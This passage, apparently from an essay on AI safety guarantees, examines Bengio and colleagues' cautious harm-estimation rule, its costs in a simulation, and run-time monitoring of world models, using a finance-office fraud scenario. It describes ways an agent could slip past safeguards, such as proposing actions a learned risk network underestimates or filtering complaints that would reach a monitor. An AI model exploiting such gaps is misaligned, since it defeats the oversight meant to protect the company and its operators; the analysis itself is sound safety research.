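| Swindlers are common in this trade | 0.09 | 20% | 0.018 |
| A known gang is behind this supplier | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |

The weighted average is 3.6%. If the gang theory is true, this is a severe underestimate.

One of the cautious rules that Bengio and colleagues study picks the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses its estimate, here 20%. They prove that once there is enough data, this estimate is never below the true chance of harm. By then the true theory has the largest weight, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

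The proof assumes that the observations are independent samples from one unchanging source. An agent breaks this assumption, because its actions affect what it observes next. The proof also gives no figure for how much data is enough.

The more realistic case uses a different rule. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. The estimate is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps the first two theories in the table and gives an estimate of 20%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and gives 90%.

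The theorem is that if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never too low, at any time or for any action. The true theory may lose weight through bad luck, but the chance that its weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. Unless that happens, its weight stays above α, so the rule keeps it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share whose price nobody expects to rise. Someone who buys it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever seeing it reach a hundred times what they paid.

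The error limit holds "for any action" the agent proposes. This matters most for an agent that searches, because an average error rate stops being valid when the agent chooses unusual actions.

### What the cautious rule costs

The theorem applies only if the true theory is on the list from the start, with a weight above zero. In the finance office, that theory must correctly describe suppliers, swindlers and, if the agent can send messages, the operator's responses to them.

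Even if the true theory is on the list, nobody knows its prior weight, because nobody knows which theory it is. If the weight is one in a million and the company wants 99% confidence, α has to be below one in 100 million, and the rule keeps a great many theories that fit the data badly. For almost any payment, at least one of them is likely to predict fraud.

In a small simulation by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, like the arms of a slot machine, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high. With 1,024 theories given equal priors, 95% confidence would require an α below about 1 in 20,000. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so few machines exploded but the agent earned little.

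With moderate values of α, the cautious rule performed about as well as the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions. The experiment therefore gives no strong reason to prefer the rule at the settings where it was useful. The researchers suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might make the rule less restrictive.

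The data can also be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. As long as every harm is recorded, the data can't distinguish the two. If some harms go unrecorded, the data start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. In the finance office, an operator who still believes that Hartwell cleans the building will record its invoices as genuine, and the system will learn from each one that such payments are safe.

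Exact calculation is also impossible for realistic sets of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate the weights. The theorem then holds only as far as the estimates are accurate. The agent that proposes actions could learn to find ones whose risk the network underestimates, a weakness the exact rule avoids. They list how to prevent this as an open problem.

### Checking the model while the system runs

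A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a backup when they disagree. If the clinic's meter shows 11 kilowatt-hours in an hour when the model allows at most 10, the system can stop all sales and charge the battery until someone has corrected the model. With luck, the mismatch appears on an ordinary working day, long before the next power cut.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such checks, as does Ammann. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls them an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right that they would add nothing to an unconditional guarantee, but a proof about outcomes holds only if the world model is accurate enough, and a run-time check tests whether it is.

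Checking the world model against measurements works only if an error shows up in them before it does damage. The clinic uses electricity every hour, so its meter has many chances to reveal the mistake. The finance office's false assumption that at most 1 in 100,000 newly approved payees is a swindler would take much longer to detect. If the true figure is 1 in 100 and the company adds five payees a year, the first swindler would take 20 years on average to appear, and the company would have lost money by the time the fraud showed up in its records.

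The company can monitor a more frequent event, the approval of new payees. If its model assumes five new payees a year, the sandbox can refuse the sixth until an auditor has reviewed the earlier approvals. This would catch an agent that got many payees approved, but not one that needed only Hartwell approved.

The measurements also have to reach the monitor without passing through the agent. The clinic's meter satisfies this condition if the AI can't alter its readings. The finance office might not satisfy it. The evidence that Hartwell is a swindler might be the office manager's complaint that nobody has cleaned the building, and that complaint would pass through the agent if the company has asked it to summarise complaints.
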